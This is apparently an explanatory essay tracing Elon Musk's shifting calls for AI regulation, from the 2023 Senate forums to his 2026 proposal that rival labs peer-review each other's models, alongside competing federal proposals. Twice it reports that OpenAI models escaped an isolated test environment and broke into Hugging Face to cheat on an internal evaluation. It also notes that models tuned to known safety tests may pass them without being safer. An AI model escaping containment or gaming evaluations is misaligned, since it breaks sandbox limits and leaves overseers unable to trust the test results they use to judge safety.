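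Elizabeth Warren attended and called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent". She also criticized the ban on senators' questions, which kept her from challenging Musk over reports that his satellite company had limited the Ukrainian military's access to its service. Her complaint has force because the ban also kept senators from testing answers about licensing or open models, even if Schumer could fairly have replied that the Ukraine question had nothing to do with AI.

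Schumer defended the closed doors by saying that guests would not "play to the press". The evidence for this is mixed. Several executives read from texts that their companies gave to reporters, so closing the room did little to make those speeches more candid. The German Marshall Fund similarly wrote that prepared remarks have limited effect if lawmakers are meant to explore the issues. Harris's argument with Zuckerberg better supports Schumer's claim, but Harris had criticized technology companies in public for years and might well have said the same at a hearing.

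Some senators thought the day worthwhile. Cantwell called it helpful, though she did not understand why it was private. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected "a nothingburger" but said she had learned a lot. All nine forums took place in private, though the public could check what guests at the later ones had asked for by reading the written statements.

### The guests' wealth and interests

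Sarah Myers West, who managed the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and found it "hard to envision" such a room representing the broader public. That figure is a poor measure of balance because Musk, Gates and Zuckerberg probably accounted for most of it. Without them, the total would have been far smaller, but industry would still have held ten of the remaining 19 seats. The number of seats better supports West's conclusion. Wiley counted herself as one of only four advocates alongside the executives, according to *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (Haddad, 2023).

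The guest list, as first reported, included no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers, and several AI ethicists complained. Schumer, who considered the final list balanced, later told Black Enterprise that every forum had included people from civil rights groups and labor. Raji said that the organizers had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be", but that it remained to be seen which voices senators would listen to. Weingarten called it an honor to represent educators, other workers and families at the forum. Shuler told reporters that labor leaders and technology executives "don't often cross paths", which is a reason to value the meeting even if labor had few seats.

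Confino observed that the executives' recommendations "largely tracked with their companies' interests". Zuckerberg defended open models two months after Meta had released one. Microsoft and OpenAI favored licensing, and both could easily afford a license. Pichai wanted government to use more AI, which Google sells. Altman claimed that everyone shared the same incentives, which is hard to believe of companies competing for the same customers.

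An interested party can still be right, and the companies' rivalry helped the senators on some questions. Krishna warned the senators that licensing could protect large companies, and Clark told them what might go wrong with open models. But the senators had to rely on the outsiders where the whole industry wanted the same thing, such as more public money for AI. At the ninth forum, when technology companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI", Matthew Biggs, a union president, objected that the bets would be made with taxpayers' money and needed strict oversight.

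## What became of the proposal, from late 2023 to December 2026

### The later forums and the Senate roadmap

Schumer held the eight remaining forums between October and December 2023, on subjects that ranged from jobs and elections to copyright. The eighth, on "doomsday scenarios", came closest to Musk's concerns. Schumer opened it by giving each of the 17 guests up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Some put their p(doom) at zero, and Stuart Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the guests with a financial interest. The guests also discussed regulatory bodies, but few senators were there to hear them. Miller names only two besides the hosts, whereas more than 60 had come in September. After the last forum, Mike Rounds said it was time for the committees "to actually step in".

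President Joe Biden had already acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order gave officials no power to stop a release, and a later president could revoke it without a vote in Congress.

The four senators behind the forums published their AI roadmap in May 2024. It did not propose an AI agency or a licensing system. It asked committees to work out when a model should have to be tested before release, one of the questions that had divided the guests. The roadmap also recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but there was "little follow up", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

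### Musk's support for regulation in 2023 and 2024

Musk again called for a referee at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, telling Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023). The day before, he had told reporters that the referee would be an independent third party that would observe the leading companies and raise the alarm if it had concerns. This body would be much weaker than the FAA, his usual model, because it could warn people about an AI system but not keep it off the market.

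In September 2023 Musk said the chance that AI would kill everyone was low. At a conference in March 2024 he said he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10 or 20 percent, though he thought the likely benefits outweighed the risk. At 10 percent, with 8 billion people alive, a regulator that removed a hundredth of the risk would prevent 8 million deaths on average. If Musk's estimate is right, the case for a strong regulator is overwhelming. But he did not explain how he arrived at it, so only people who already trust his judgment have reason to accept it.

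His most concrete commitment came on 26 August 2024, when he posted that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, though he found it "a tough call". The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. xAI was preparing to train models on that scale, so the bill would have bound Musk's own company. His support is the best evidence that he did not want regulation only for his rivals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

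### Trump's return and Musk's time in government

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025. The orders he issued over the following year mostly dealt with deregulation and state laws, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. One, from December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

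Musk was part of this administration until late May 2025, leading its cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. He says he used his only private meeting with Obama to ask for AI regulation. He had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and had months of access to him, but he does not seem to have called publicly for an AI regulator in that time. He may have raised the idea in private, but if so, it had no visible effect on policy.

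Musk's own company, xAI, also set a poor example on oversight. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading laboratories typically publish alongside a frontier model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities. xAI published a report in August, after the criticism.

In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that this would force it to give away trade secrets. The lawsuit suggests that xAI would fight a rule it considered harmful to its business, as Musk said carmakers had fought seatbelts. It doesn't contradict his calls for a referee, because showing a secret to a regulator is different from publishing it.

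### The June 2026 order

The administration partly changed course in June 2026, after AI models had become good at finding serious security flaws in software. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called Trump's new executive order a notable departure from his "innovation first" approach. The order lets developers submit a model to the government for safety testing before release but explicitly rules out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder. An earlier draft required a 90-day review. The Next Web reports that the White House cut this to a voluntary 30-day window and attributes the change to the pro-industry faction there.

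The order also gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a way to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was the obvious body to do the testing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to check unreleased models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

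Two days after the order, *Roll Call* reported on a draft House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### Musk proposes peer review

Musk set out a different plan in an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July 2026. He wanted the leading AI companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and to give one another a week or two with each new model before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, the government would act only if one company flagged a problem and the developer was not working to fix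 it.

Musk doubted that officials could do the job themselves, saying that someone in government who lacks deep technical understanding and "isn't driving the frontier of AI" would find it hard to know whether a model should be released. He wanted peer review to start "immediately" and thought even six months was a long delay. *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also wanted Chinese developers to take part and companies to report risks to both Washington and Beijing.

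Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they did not share unreleased models, and xAI was not a member. Musk would also have to work with Sam Altman, whom he was fighting in court over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company. He said, "If we have to talk, we'll talk."

Musk recorded the interview on 20 July. Later that week, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation.

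Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a rival proposal on 14 July. He wanted a "Frontier AI Standards Body" that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that testing before release would be voluntary at first, and that the body's reviews could later become binding. Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision and can fine or expel them. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) used Musk's word, "referee", for the proposed body.

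This falls between the two ideas Musk has supported, since the testers would be specialists with no model of their own to sell. One weakness, which Kahn (2026) points out in *Demis Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA for AI gains momentum*, is that FINRA itself has long faced concerns about conflicts of interest. Nevertheless, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that industry and the administration could soon agree on something like the proposal.

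### The September calls for a slowdown

In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of AI laboratories urged the government to develop ways of controlling how fast AI advances. They wanted government involved because a company that slows down alone falls behind less cautious rivals, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had made the same argument to the governors in 2017.

On 11 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said his company and its competitors must slow down. He promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He also called for government regulation and an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety. Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

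Musk shared Amodei's essay with the comment "Dario is right". News reports then counted him among the executives who wanted a slowdown or more government oversight. Four days after the essay, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he said he had meant only that AI was now very dangerous, not that he endorsed Amodei's regulatory plan. He added that he had already tried to clarify this on X, but that far fewer people had noticed. In 2023, outlets had similarly reported his forecast of an AI agency as a demand for one.

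Trump rejected the calls for an AI slowdown. "We can put guardrails," he told reporters on 13 September, but he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). The next day he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". He also wanted to stay ahead of China, and a lot of money was at stake. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had put the share of the stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40 percent.

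Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House, while Democrats pressed for stronger action. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, listed several things Congress had failed to do and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

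Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology firms of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

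### Musk's case at the All-In Summit

The fullest account of Musk's remarks on 15 September is 李's abridged transcript, in Chinese translation, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Musk said that companies should not grade their own homework, because they will always miss something. Writers have the same problem when they proofread their own books. He proposed that each developer open its unreleased model to competitors, who would run their own safety tests and raise the alarm if they found a problem.

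He also worried about overfitting. A developer that keeps adjusting a model to do well on a known set of tests may end up with a model that passes those tests but is no safer. Tests that somebody else wrote are harder to prepare for.

The host asked whether companies would use the access to steal from one another. Musk answered that it would be visible in the logs. A competitor that tried to distill a model, by training its own system on the model's answers, would leave a record. Logs would be less useful against a tester who noticed what a rival's model could do and adjusted their own plans.

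The plan again included China. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported it a week before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, when a sweeping AI agreement between the two governments looked unlikely. An arrangement among companies would not need a government agreement, and Musk said that nobody had to convene the United Nations first. But both governments would be very unlikely to ignore it if their leading companies began giving each other unreleased models.

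Musk said that more regulation might be necessary over time and that Congress might eventually create some kind of regulatory body.

凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) credits Musk with a popular line from the event, which mocks companies that warn of a 10 percent chance of human extinction and then ask investors to buy their shares. The line is probably not his, because the host says it in the transcript.

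### Can rivals replace a referee?

| | Referee, 2023 | Peer review, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A government regulator | Rival AI companies, including Chinese ones |
| When | Musk did not say; a regulator like the FAA would act before release | In the week or two before release |
| Power | To make companies obey safety rules | To raise the alarm; government steps in if the developer does nothing |
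| Main conflict of interest | Officials may rely on the industry for expertise and future jobs | The testers compete with the developer for customers |
| Needed to start | An act of Congress | The companies' consent |

Musk had compared a regulator to a sports referee, but under the new proposal AI companies would police one another. He had suggested something similar two months before the forum, when he proposed an industry body like the Motion Picture Association. In 2023 he told reporters that AI needed a regulator, but in the 2026 proposal industry policing would come first and Congress might add a regulator later.

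The best argument for the change is speed. Congress had spent three years on the subject without passing a law that set up a regulator, while companies could start testing each other's models within weeks. The companies also employ many of the people who know how frontier models fail, and they can pay salaries that a federal agency cannot match.

Several testers should also find more flaws than one tester would. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of four rival laboratories has an even chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only one time in 16. The real chance would be higher, because the laboratories use similar methods and would often overlook the same things, but together they would probably still miss less than a developer checking its own work.

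There was a small precedent in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic briefly tested each other's models to find blind spots in their own evaluations. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* called this a rare collaboration. But the models were already public, so neither company had to delay a product or reveal one early. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to its models, saying the team had broken its terms of service, which suggests that such arrangements between competitors are fragile.

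Enforcement is the biggest problem. If xAI says that a new OpenAI model is dangerous and OpenAI disagrees, the government has to decide who is right, which requires technical judgment that Musk thinks officials lack. The government would therefore need its own experts and the legal power to stop the release, which together make up most of a regulator.

The testers' motives are a problem too. A company could exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor's launch, or go easy on a competitor that will soon be testing the company's own model. Publishing the test results would help with exaggeration, because other experts could check the reported flaws, but flaws the tester left out would be much harder to notice.

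Musk's precedent of film ratings does not solve this. American studios set up the ratings system in 1968 under the threat of government censorship, and it kept the government out. But the industry's ratings body uses a board of parents to rate films, rather than rival studios, and cinemas enforce the ratings by turning children away. This makes film ratings a closer precedent for Hassabis's plan than for Musk's.

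Peer review in the last two weeks before release would also come too late for some accidents, because models can cause them earlier, during internal testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

Finally, antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Peer review would be such an agreement and could let one company delay another's product, so some companies may refuse to join without legal protection. Amodei had asked for a waiver for this sort of reason. A waiver has to come from the government, so peer review may still depend on it.

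Musk does not seem to have said anything further in public about peer review or a regulator between October and early December 2026.

### Federal powers in December 2026

By December the administration had gone beyond its June order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, although the June order had ruled out mandatory approval.

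So the executive branch exercises some of a referee's powers. CAISI can test a model if the developer agrees, and the White House can press companies to accept audits and wait for approval. But Congress has given no agency general power to set safety rules for frontier models, license them or fine their developers. The current arrangement could end as suddenly as Biden's did. States also have some powers. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them if they don't.

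Three bills would strengthen federal oversight. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the drafts of June and September, none would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system, much like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. Both bills would rely on independent organizations for testing.

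Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is still a discussion draft. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release, which would address the kind of accident that peer review misses. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI development.

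The bill would create a far more powerful referee than Musk described. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, those measures would not apply until the second half of 2028.
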